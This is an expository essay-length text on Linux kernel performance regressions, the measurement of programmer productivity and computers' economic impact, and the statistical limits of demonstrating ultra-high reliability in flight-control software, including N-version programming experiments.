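*An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations* (Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2019) timed the operations that matter most to popular applications, such as reading a file, sending data and starting a process, in every kernel version from 3.0 to 4.20 on the same server. Three-quarters of the operations were slower than seven years earlier. Most of those slowed by at least 50 percent, and some took twice as long.

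Ren and colleagues traced the major slowdowns to eleven changes: four security measures, four new features and three configuration errors or omissions. They found the change behind the largest slowdown, disabled it and repeated the process. The changes varied greatly in how much they benefited users.

One of the security measures protects against Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let a program read the kernel's memory. The processor fetched data before it had finished checking whether the program was allowed to see it, and traces of the data stayed in the cache. Kernel developers removed nearly all of the kernel's memory from the page tables that a processor uses while it runs an ordinary program. The processor now has to switch tables whenever a program enters or leaves the kernel. Switching takes 400 to 500 clock cycles, while entering and leaving used to take fewer than 100. The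 timed operations slowed by 22 percent on average, and small reads by about 60 percent. The change protected users, and it is odd to blame software for the slowdown, since the kernel was making up for a fault in the hardware.

A second measure guards against Spectre, a related flaw. Some instructions jump to a destination that the program looks up as it runs, and processors save time by guessing the destination in advance. Attackers found ways to steer the guess. The fix prevents the guessing, which adds about 30 cycles to each jump. It slowed the *select* call, which programs use to wait on many network connections, by 68 percent. Ren and colleagues rewrote the code to test for the most common destinations first and jump straight to them, which cut the slowdown to 5.7 percent and kept the protection.

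A similar case is memory accounting, which software containers depend on to limit how much memory each group of programs can use. It slowed the release of large blocks of memory by as much as 81 percent, even for people who never used it. Developers began to optimise it six and a half years after it first appeared, and the slowdown fell to 9 percent.

The worst regression had no benefit. Several releases of Ubuntu, a popular distribution of Linux, shipped with a Linux debugging aid called forced context tracking switched on by mistake. It slowed the 28 tests by 50 percent on average. Ubuntu's developers turned off the feature that had brought it in, but the debugging aid stayed on, and users waited 11 months for a working fix.

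Most people notice less of a slowdown than these timings show, because programs spend only part of their time in the kernel. Disabling all eleven changes sped up Redis, a widely used database, by 19 percent on average and 56 percent at most. It sped up the Apache web server by 6.5 percent on average. Users can switch off eight of the changes in the settings, although disabling the security measures removes their protection.

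### Why a fix can break something else

Regression testing means rerunning, after every change, the tests that earlier versions passed. For much of the kernel, the required result is whatever earlier versions produced. Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, insists that a compiled program that runs on one version must run on all later versions on the same hardware. Brown (2026) reports in *Zack's Kernel News* that Torvalds treats any breakage as a kernel bug to fix immediately.

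Speed tests are harder to judge because timings vary from run to run. Ren and colleagues repeated each measurement 10,000 times and took a value from the fastest runs, which other activity disturbed least. They argued that frequent, lightweight tests like these would easily have caught mistakes like the debugging aid.

Once a test fails, developers can find the responsible change by testing the version midway between the last good one and the first bad one, keeping the half in which the failure first appears, and repeating. Fifteen rounds are enough to find one bad change among 20,000, provided the test is reliable each time.

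Every fix adds new code and may change behaviour that other code depends on. The developers who wrote the Meltdown protection added an optimisation that let the processor keep its stored address translations when it switched page tables. This cut the slowdown of the shortest read from 113 to 47 percent. But it also made discarding a single translation slower, so the slowdown in one test that released a medium-sized block of memory rose from 18 to 53 percent.

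Improvements can also introduce ordinary faults. In versions 2.6.16 and 2.6.17, developers began replacing an older kind of lock with a purpose-built one. Palix and colleagues found that 32 of the 36 new locking faults in those versions involved the new lock.

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examined kernel security fixes that later needed another fix. Developers noticed most of the problems within 50 to 200 days, but one fix for a flaw from 2005 contained a spelling error that went unnoticed for 1,564 days and caused a new data leak. The paper also reports that the delay has shortened over the years. Part of that decrease may be due to missing data, since a recent fix whose defect will take four years to find cannot be in the data yet.

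### The kernel in 2025 and 2026

The kernel's source passed 40 million lines in early 2025, twice its size in 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) gives 41.6 million lines for version 7.4, in November 2026, of which 31.4 million are code and the rest are comments and blank lines. The code alone is about three times what Palix and colleagues measured in 2011, though they counted only C code. The blogger sk counted 43 million lines in an earlier version, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, so the figure depends partly on what the counting tool includes. sk sees the size as a sign of how much hardware Linux supports, not of bloat.

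The kernel's rate of change has risen faster than its size. Slashdot reports about 10,000 changes in the opening phase of version 6.14, in early 2025, and 19,671 in that of version 7.4, as developers turned to AI to find and fix faults. If new faults still arrive in proportion to changes, as they did up to 2011, each release now adds far more of them, and the kernel will stay reliable only if fixes increase to match.

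The number of reported vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how the Linux kernel's faults have changed over successive versions. In 2024 the kernel project began issuing its own CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, and it assigns one to almost any fix that might affect security. That change alone sharply increased the count. No earlier empirical study had focused on the kernel since this change, according to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), so there is no long record to compare with.

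Brown describes a run of serious kernel flaws in 2026, including Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. They led Artem Tashkinov to argue that the kernel's process for issuing urgent fixes breaks down when core parts are affected.

Recent research on how long faults last often measures from a later starting point than Palix and colleagues did. *SoK* (2026) measures the time from first recorded crash to patch for 6,946 repaired faults found through syzbot, an automated system that feeds the kernel large numbers of unusual inputs. Faults that make the kernel hang or use memory it has already freed took longest to patch. Null pointer faults were patched quickly, perhaps because the crash points directly to the cause. A fault may have been in the code for years before syzbot first triggered it, so these delays are a poor guide to its full age.

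### Lehman's laws

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied the growth of OS/360 at IBM, began publishing his laws of software evolution in 1974. They concern programs that people use in a changing world, rather than ones that solve a fixed problem such as sorting a list. One law holds that people must keep adapting such a program or it becomes less and less satisfactory. Another holds that its complexity grows unless someone works to reduce it. Lehman later added that its quality will appear to decline unless people maintain it rigorously and adapt it to its surroundings.

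The kernel's fault counts fit the laws, but the word "unless" makes the laws hard to refute because almost any counts would fit. One can say that developers did too little maintenance when faults per line doubled before 2001, and enough when the rate fell after 2003.

Ren and colleagues found a clearer example of apparent decline, in which the kernel's code stayed the same but the processors changed. To decide how to clear out old address translations, the kernel assumed that a processor could store 64 of them, but newer Intel processors had a second store that held 1,024. Code that had worked well before now cleared the whole store when it should have removed ten entries, and some later reads took up to 50 percent longer. The simple correction came six months after the new processors did.

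Linux's growth fits Lehman's findings less well. In the systems he studied, growth tended to slow with age, which he attributed to mounting complexity, but Linux has kept growing for three decades. One likely reason is that drivers made up 57 percent of the code by 2011, and most drivers rarely interact with each other. A new driver adds thousands of lines but few interactions, so the complexity Brooks worried about rises more slowly than the line count.

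A large part of the work on Linux still goes into preventing decline. Ren and colleagues report that Red Hat and Suse, which sell versions of Linux to businesses, normally spent 6 to 18 months optimising a new kernel before releasing it to customers.

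## Productivity studies of programmers and of computers in the economy

Almost anyone who commissions software pays mostly for skilled labour. Brooks expected no single invention to raise programmers' productivity tenfold within a decade. Estimates of how much it has risen depend on how researchers measure a programmer's output, which they have argued about since the 1960s.

### How much programmers differ

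The best-known early figure on programmer productivity is a by-product of a 1968 experiment on debugging. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant tested whether programmers removed errors faster with direct access to a computer or when they handed in each test run and waited two hours for the result. Twelve professionals with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a 400-cell maze. Each person debugged one program online and the other offline.

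The online programmers finished sooner, although the clock kept running during the two-hour waits. Readers mostly remembered how widely individuals varied. On the algebra program, the slowest took 170 hours and the fastest 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

In 1981 Dickey reexamined the original data in *Programmer Variability* and found that the slowest programmer had used machine language and waited for each run, while the fastest had used a high-level language on a time-shared machine. Dickey attributed only a 5-to-1 range to the programmers themselves. By then the larger figure had spread from the 1968 Garmisch conference into the trade press and textbooks. Dickey's list of works that cite the experiment includes Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*.

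Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, objected to comparing the best person with the worst. If one programmer in a hundred is extremely slow, a sample of 12 probably won't include that person and a sample of 1,200 almost certainly will, so the ratio grows with sample size. Prechelt instead split each group into a faster and a slower half and compared the median person in each. In data from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, with 614 participants, the slower half typically took about twice as long. Many participants were students, and some finished quickly by handing in worse work.

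Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (2023), controlled for quality by sending back unsatisfactory solutions until they were good enough. Across 21 tasks, the top half of developers were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. About 30 percent of the variance came from the same developer doing better on some tasks than others, so part of any gap between two people on one task is luck.

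By Jørgensen's figure, a company that replaced the slower half of its programmers with people as good as the faster half would produce about 42 percent more. That gain is worthwhile, but the company can make it only once. Differences between programmers also make it hard to tell whether a new tool helps. Prechelt found that these differences were much larger than the typical difference between two experimental conditions, so the result of a small trial may depend more on who happened to be in each group than on the tool.

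### Lines of code and function points

Because the experiments give every participant the same task, researchers can compare productivity without defining a unit of output. They need such a unit outside the laboratory, where every project is different.

Lines of code, the obvious unit for measuring programmer productivity, can make the slower programmer look more productive. In an example from the University of St Andrews' *Cross-language productivity comparisons*, a system takes 5,000 lines in assembly language, a readable form of machine code, or 1,500 lines in C. The assembly programmer writes 714 lines a month and the C programmer 300, so the assembly programmer looks more than twice as productive but takes seven months to finish, compared with five for the C programmer. A better language cuts the number of lines much more than it cuts the time spent on design and testing, which the programmer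 has to do either way.

IBM developed function points in the 1970s to get around this. Jones, in *Do Software*, adds that lines of code also don't measure work on requirements, design or documentation. To count function points, a trained person lists the inputs, reports, queries, stored files and links to other programs in a program's specification, and weights each for complexity. An input screen of average complexity scores 4, a report 5 and a stored file 10, so a small library program with four screens, three reports and two files scores 51, whatever programming language it is written in. If the St Andrews system were worth 35 function points, the assembly programmer would have produced five a month and the C programmer seven.

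The two units can show opposite trends because

function points per hour = lines per hour ÷ lines per function point.

When languages become more powerful, each function needs fewer lines of code, so output in function points rises faster than output in lines. When developers must add security checks, error handling and links to other systems, each function needs more lines, so output in lines can go up while output in function points goes down.

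Function points don't measure reliability. A payroll program that crashes every week scores as many points as one with the same features that never crashes, so a team that spends longer on testing looks less productive by this measure, even if its customers are much better off.

### Comparing countries

Cusumano, MacCormack and colleagues (2003), in *A Global Survey of Software Development Practices*, collected figures on 104 finished projects. They measured output in new lines of code and counted the defects reported in the first year after delivery.

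| | Projects | Median lines per programmer-month | Median defects per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 24 | 209 | 3.3 |
| Japan | 27 | 469 | 0.5 |
| United States | 31 | 270 | 3.0 |
| Europe and other | 22 | 436 | 5.0 |

The Japanese projects produced 74 percent more lines per month than the American ones with a sixth of the defects, so teams in this sample did not have to choose between speed and quality. Every Indian project wrote a detailed design before coding, but only 32 percent of the American ones did.

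These figures don't support a ranking of countries. Cusumano and colleagues recruited projects through their contacts and did not adjust for programming language or type of software. They also suspected that well-managed projects were more likely to take part, because the survey asked for so much data. The defect counts look low compared with other collections. *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* (Reifer, 2017) gives the norm at release as 1 to 3 defects per thousand lines, which is 30 to 100 times the survey's overall median. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what people count as a defect.

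### Change over time

Collections of project records that span decades disagree about whether programmers have become more productive.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* (Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2005) covers 602 Finnish projects from 1978 to 2003. Average output rose by about a third, from 0.177 function points an hour in projects up to 1994 to 0.233 in those from 1997 on. Most of the improvement came before the early 1990s. Banking roughly doubled its output per hour, while manufacturing, the most productive sector throughout, did not change. Insurance projects, among the least productive, made up a growing share of the records, so the true gain may be somewhat larger.

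The company that ran a project accounted for 26 percent of the variation in productivity and the year accounted for 8 percent, so knowing the supplier would have helped a customer predict how long a project would take more than knowing the year.

Other collections show different trends. ISBSG's *Global IT Industry Productivity Is Worse Now* (2011), an announcement from a group that collects project records worldwide, reports that productivity fell by 66 percent between 1989 and 2009. Reifer's 1,000 projects show a gain of 2 to 3 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development*, from a company that sells estimating tools, covers more than 10,000 business projects since 1980. It shows productivity peaking in the 1990s and staying flat since 2000, as measured by the company's own index.

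Units cannot fully explain the difference between the ISBSG and Reifer results. ISBSG counted function points and Reifer reported lines of code, but Reifer received most of his data in function points and converted it to lines. Firms volunteer their records to all these collections, and the mix of firms changes.

Measured productivity depends heavily on definitions. Reifer calculates that counting comments and blank lines adds 20 to 40 percent to a program's size. Starting the measurement at detailed design instead of at requirements raises measured productivity by 40 to 60 percent. Either change could match or exceed the gain he found over ten years.

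Differences in quality also make productivity harder to compare. Reifer estimates that a telecommunications team that let through 3 to 10 defects per thousand lines instead of 1 to 3 could raise its output by 18 to 40 percent. Almost none of ISBSG's projects used formal quality assurance in the early 1990s, but nearly 80 percent did by 2008. Some of the fall in their productivity may be due to the extra work of making software that works better.

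QSM measures the reliability of new software directly, as the average time a newly released system runs before a defect appears during its first month in use. The median rose from 3.5 days in the 1980s to 5.4 days in the most recent decade, an improvement of about half in some 40 years. Even that overstates programmers' progress, because the median release now contains 75 percent less new code. If defects were proportional to new code, the time between them should have quadrupled. The comparison is rough, since old code that a release leaves unchanged can also fail.

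None of these collections is a random sample, and I would not trust any of them to be accurate within a factor of two. But they show changes of similar size. The Finnish gain of a third took roughly fourteen years, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, while the official US price of computing power fell more than tenfold.

### The price of software and of computers

The price of a given amount of computing equipment fell by a factor of about 7,800 between 1959 and 2025, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for computers. The bureau's index for software fell by a factor of 2.5 over the same years, and it rose for a decade after 1972.

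Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality because next year's $1,000 machine is better than this year's. They estimate how much buyers pay for characteristics such as speed and memory, then use the estimates to calculate what a machine of constant quality would cost. If the new $1,000 machine does twice as much, the price index falls even though the machine's price has not changed.

Packaged software, which many customers buy, and custom software, which a firm commissions for itself, have had very different price histories. The table combines the computer index with the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, which sets 2017 at 100.

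| | 1985 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 3,847 | 102 | 38-fold |
| Packaged software | 756 | 91 | 8-fold |
| Custom software | 110 | 89 | 1.2-fold |

The packaged figure fits Brooks's advice to buy software instead of building it. The custom figure does not confirm that programming is hardly any cheaper than it was in 1985, although it seems to.

Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, explain how the Bureau of Economic Analysis, where both work, estimates price changes for custom software. Each custom system is built only once, so there is no identical product to price a year later. The bureau originally tracked programmers' wages and other costs, and assumed that programmers' productivity never changed. Since 2003 it has weighted those costs at 75 percent and the price of packaged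 software at 25 percent.

Suppose a system takes 100 hours to build at $50 an hour, and ten years later a team with better tools builds the same system in 50 hours at the same wage. The price has halved, but the wage part of the index is unchanged. The index is therefore weak evidence that programmers have not improved, because it mostly reflects the bureau's assumption that they have not.

Strassner and Wasshausen also describe trial indexes that the bureau built from about 8,000 projects with function-point counts. Between 2006 and 2013 the trial indexes fell by 10 to 25 percent a year, while the published index rose by about 1 percent a year. Over those seven years, the trial indexes imply that custom software became 52 to 87 percent cheaper, while the published index implies that it became 7 percent more expensive. The trial results varied widely from year to year, and a lower price per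 function point may reflect work sent to lower-wage countries instead of faster programming.

The official computer price index has barely moved since 2012, while other economists' estimates show computer prices falling much faster. No version of either index measures how often programs fail, except to the extent that buyers pay more for programs that work.

### Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that you could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour had grown by nearly 3 percent a year from the late 1940s to 1973. It then grew by about 1.5 percent a year until the mid-1990s, while businesses bought more and more computers.

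One explanation for the productivity slowdown after 1973 is that the statistics missed the gains from computers. A bank that installs cash machines lets customers withdraw money at midnight, but its measured output may not rise. Until 1999 the US national accounts did not count business spending on software as investment, so most of it never appeared in final output. However, the output of banks and hospitals was also hard to measure before 1973, so poor measurement can account for the slowdown only if it became worse.

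The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), argued that firms had not yet reorganised around computers. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who did switch often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large productivity gains came mostly in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

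David's comparison with electricity explains how a useful technology can go decades without showing up in national productivity figures. It is less helpful for predicting when the gains will appear or for distinguishing a slow success from a failure, and it relies on a technology that we already know succeeded.

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist who had studied computer use at the telephone industry's research company, blamed the software. In *The Trouble with Computers* (1995) he argued that computers had done very well where they replaced people, as in switching telephone calls, and poorly where they were supposed to help people do office work. He thought programs had too many features and were too hard to use because designers seldom watched ordinary users try them. His complaint resembles Wirth's but concerns the user's time rather than the machine's. If Landauer was right, better design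 should have come before any recovery in productivity. The recovery began at about the time his book appeared, with no obvious large improvement in ease of use beforehand.

### Why a fast-growing input adds little at first

The remaining explanation is arithmetic. Growth accounting, a method that Solow himself pioneered, divides the growth of output among its sources. An input's contribution is

its share of national income × its growth rate.

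The share serves as the weight because a firm in a competitive market pays roughly as much for an input as it adds to the firm's output.

Suppose computers earn their owners $5 billion a year in an economy with an output of $1,000 billion, a share of 0.5 percent. If the stock of computers grows by 25 percent in a year, it adds 25 percent of $5 billion, or $1.25 billion, which raises total output by 0.125 percent. Even with computers growing that fast, the effect is too small to see among the economy's ordinary fluctuations. To add a full percentage point at that growth rate, computers would need a share of 4 percent.

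Rapid growth in the quantity of computers does not quickly raise their share of the economy's income, because the price of their services is falling. If the quantity grows by 25 percent a year and the price falls by 15 percent, computers' total earnings are multiplied by 1.25 × 0.85, an increase of about 6 percent. That is not much faster than the dollar value of a whole economy grows with moderate inflation.

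Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, made a careful version of this calculation in 1994 and concluded that computers were too small a part of the capital stock to have added much to growth. This explains most of the puzzle for the 1980s if computers earned a normal return. The method assumes they did, so it cannot rule out Landauer's suspicion that much of the money was wasted.

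### The revival of 1995 to 2004

From about 1995 to 2004, American output per hour again grew at close to 3 percent a year, in large part because of computers. Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2000 that about two-thirds of the acceleration between the first and second halves of the 1990s came from firms' use of information technology and from greater efficiency in making computers and chips. The Bureau of Economic Analysis computer index fell by about 14 percent a year from 1990 to 1995 and by about 22 percent a year over the next five years.

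The revival showed that computers can raise national productivity and that the effect can take decades to appear, but not how much of the gain came from using them. A good part came from the industries that made the equipment, and that part did not depend on better office software. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, long argued that the rest of the economy had gained much less than enthusiasts claimed.

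Productivity kept rising after 2000, when spending on technology slumped, which favours David's view that firms were still learning to use what they had bought. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned businesses in Britain got more out of their computers than other businesses there, and traced this to differences in how the businesses managed people. Their finding also favours David's view, and suggests that the same software can be worth more in one firm than in another.

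After about 2004, productivity growth fell back to roughly 1.5 percent a year, even as smartphones and cloud computing spread. Proposed explanations include the end of rapid falls in hardware prices, but none is generally accepted.

### AI in the national figures

Surveys of firms about AI show a pattern much like the one Solow described. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covers almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent of all the firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The productivity figures are managers' impressions, and few firms measure output per hour well enough to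 notice a gain of 1 percent.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation before the current systems existed, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain staff, reorganise work and clean up its data. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a week, and the firm moves five of them to this work for a year. Measured output per worker falls by 5 percent, because statisticians count the hours of the five but not the improved organisation they are building. If the 100 workers later make 110 units a week, measured productivity is 10 percent higher than at the start. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J. The paper corrects for this kind of hidden investment around computer hardware and software, and estimates that the level of US productivity in 2017 was almost 16 percent above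 the official figure.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, provides some direct evidence of a dip. It found that American manufacturers who adopted AI lost productivity at first, and that early adopters who survived grew faster later. The data end in 2021, so they mostly cover prediction and inspection systems, not language models.

Critics object that the theory fits too many outcomes. During the dip, a firm that is investing wisely looks the same as one that is wasting its money, and only the later rise distinguishes them. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade, and suggested that the rise had begun. He wrote before the government published a full-year figure. Output per hour also rises when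 hiring slows while spending holds up, and one good year is well within normal fluctuation.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu forecast a small productivity gain from AI, using much the same arithmetic as for computers in the 1980s. He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6 percent of output and cut their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of less than 0.7 percent over the decade. The method is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the 4.6 percent. Acemoglu based that figure on what AI could do by 2023, and AI agents can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

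Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and experiments have directly measured its effect on their work. But even a large gain in their productivity would be hard to find in national figures. If programmers' pay is 2 percent of national income and AI lets them do the same work in half the time, the saving is 1 percent of national income. Spread over five years, that adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

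Economic statistics might not record a gain in programmers' productivity, because national accounts value the software that firms write for themselves largely by what programmers earn. If a team writes twice as much useful software for the same pay, the official measure of software investment hardly changes. The gain would appear in the productivity figures only later, and only if the extra software made the rest of the firm's work more efficient.

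## Flight-control software and the proof that failures are rare

Productivity figures barely reflect how often programs fail, but civil aviation regulators specify acceptable failure rates numerically. In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers move the control surfaces on the wings and tail in response to the pilot's commands, so a software failure can cause a crash.

US rules define a catastrophic failure as one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, and require it to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2009) explains how this requirement became a numerical limit. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If engineers identify 100 different failures that could destroy an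 aircraft, and the fleet may suffer about one accident at most, each failure must occur less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

The most successful types now have thousands of aircraft. For 5,000 aircraft, the same calculation allows about 50 crashes, so the limit is tolerable only if most of the 100 failures are much rarer than it requires.

### A billion hours of testing

Engineers use the term ultra-high reliability for failure rates below about one in ten million per hour. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would need to show that a program had reached it. They assumed that the program fails on each input with the same small probability. Failures then arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, and the chance of at least one in *t* hours is

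1 − e^(−λ*t*),

which is almost exactly λ*t* when λ*t* is small.

If the chance of failure in a 10-hour flight must be 10⁻⁹, the failure rate λ is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers could run 10,000 copies at once and still wait 114 years on average for one failure, and one failure is too few for a confident estimate. Even if the target were ten times looser, at one failure in a billion hours, they would wait 11 years on average with 10,000 copies.

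Some programs can process inputs much faster in a test than in service. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day could reach the same target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, and in 1993 processing them took most of its computer's capacity.

Faster computers have weakened this part of the argument. If a test centre could run 10,000 copies at 1,000 times real speed, it would complete 10¹⁰ hours of testing in six weeks. The difficulty would then be making the simulated flights realistic. Test results predict failures in service only if the inputs occur in the same proportions as in service, and a simulator's designers are likely to overlook the strange combinations of conditions that cause failures, such as an iced sensor during an unusual manoeuvre. Someone must also work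 out the correct output for every test.

### What a failure-free test shows

Testing a program for *t* hours without a failure puts an upper limit on its failure rate. If the program fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failures in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). This chance is 5 percent when λ*t* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, and it is smaller at any higher failure rate. Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*t*, a result known as the rule of three.

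A thousand hours of testing without a failure support a failure rate below one in 333 hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy of the software. If the program fails once in a test of *t* hours, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*t*, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to show the same rate. The same arithmetic applies to road tests of self-driving cars, with miles in place of hours.

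Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior beliefs with evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours, so a billion hours without failure give only a 50% chance of a billion more.

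An observer who already trusts the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand. That person has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

The developers' record is only weak evidence that their next system will succeed. If all *n* systems built with a method have succeeded, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes out of 20, the next system still has a one in 22 chance of falling short.

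### Why debugging yields less and less

Testing also improves programs, because programmers fix the faults it reveals. The failure rate then falls, which engineers call reliability growth. Littlewood and Strigini tracked it during the testing of a military-style command and control system. After each batch of failures, they used a statistical model to estimate how long the program would run before failing again.

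| Failures so far | Total test time | Mean time to failure | Test time ÷ mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold, but the total test time rose almost twelvefold. These figures come from one program and one model, although Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the same pattern consistently.

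Testers find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. Suppose a program has two faults, one that causes a failure every 10 hours on average and another that causes one every 10,000 hours. The first will probably turn up on the first day of testing, and fixing it makes the program about a thousand times more reliable. The second takes, on average, more than a year of continuous running to find.

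Programs can contain huge numbers of faults of the second kind. In IBM's records of some large systems, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A customer with one machine can ignore such a fault, but a vendor with 10,000 machines in use can expect it to cause about two errors a year. Since 5,000 years is about 44 million hours, a single fault of this kind that could crash an airliner would put the failure rate at more than twenty times the one-in-a-billion limit.

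Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure trends of six small experimental programs to estimate how long debugging would take to reach ultra-high reliability. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as testers removed the first few faults. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the flight-control target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would have taken 340,000 years. The estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

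These calculations also assume that every fix works. Linux developers have often introduced new faults while repairing old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. For safety-critical software, the only direct way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the changed program for a long time without failure, so the rule of three applies again.

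### Voting among independent versions

Hardware engineers get high reliability from unreliable parts by running several copies and taking a majority vote. If three computers each fail once in 10,000 hours for unrelated physical reasons, two will rarely fail together. Software engineers hoped to do the same by having separate teams each write the same program from one specification, an approach called N-version programming. If three versions fail independently, each on a fraction *p* of inputs, a majority vote among them fails on about 3*p*² of inputs. When *p* is one in a million, that is three in a trillion.

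In the mid-1980s Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, passed more than 99.9 percent.

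At least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 126. Eight versions failed together on two tests. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved more than one version, and versions from both universities shared them.

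Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a vote among three versions picked at random would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for a typical single version. That is 19 times better, but it would have been more than 600 times better if the versions had failed independently.

Shared mistakes are only part of the explanation, because some inputs are also harder than others. Suppose that 99 percent of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, and that each version has a separate 10 percent chance of failing on each of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one in a million. These two fail together on one in 10,000, because both fail only on the hard inputs.

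The versions were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not carry over to other programs, and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Its advocates still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Other experiments have since confirmed that versions tend to fail together.

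Butler and Finelli argued that better experiments could not show the method to be reliable enough for flight control. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test for 100 years, see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. They would then estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 failures in 10 billion hours, when it was actually one in 10 million. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as measuring the reliability of a single program.

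Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in N-version programming has returned because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce. Versions from the same model, or from models trained on much the same text, seem at least as likely to share mistakes as versions written by students at two universities.

### How software became dependable anyway

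In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Tony Hoare, who helped found the study of program proofs, conceded that experts had been too gloomy. He cited a study of several thousand deaths linked to computers, of which only about ten were attributed to software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment. Investigators may have missed some, since a software failure can leave no trace, but experts had warned of far worse for twenty years.

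Hoare credited ordinary engineering practice for software's reliability. Managers made designers defend their work to experienced colleagues, testers wrote severe tests before the code existed, and programmers removed errors from products already in use. Programmers also over-engineered, for example by rechecking for conditions that other code should already have ruled out. He compared bugs to two populations of mosquitoes. People swat the vicious ones early because they bite at once, and can then live comfortably with a much larger swarm that hardly ever bites.

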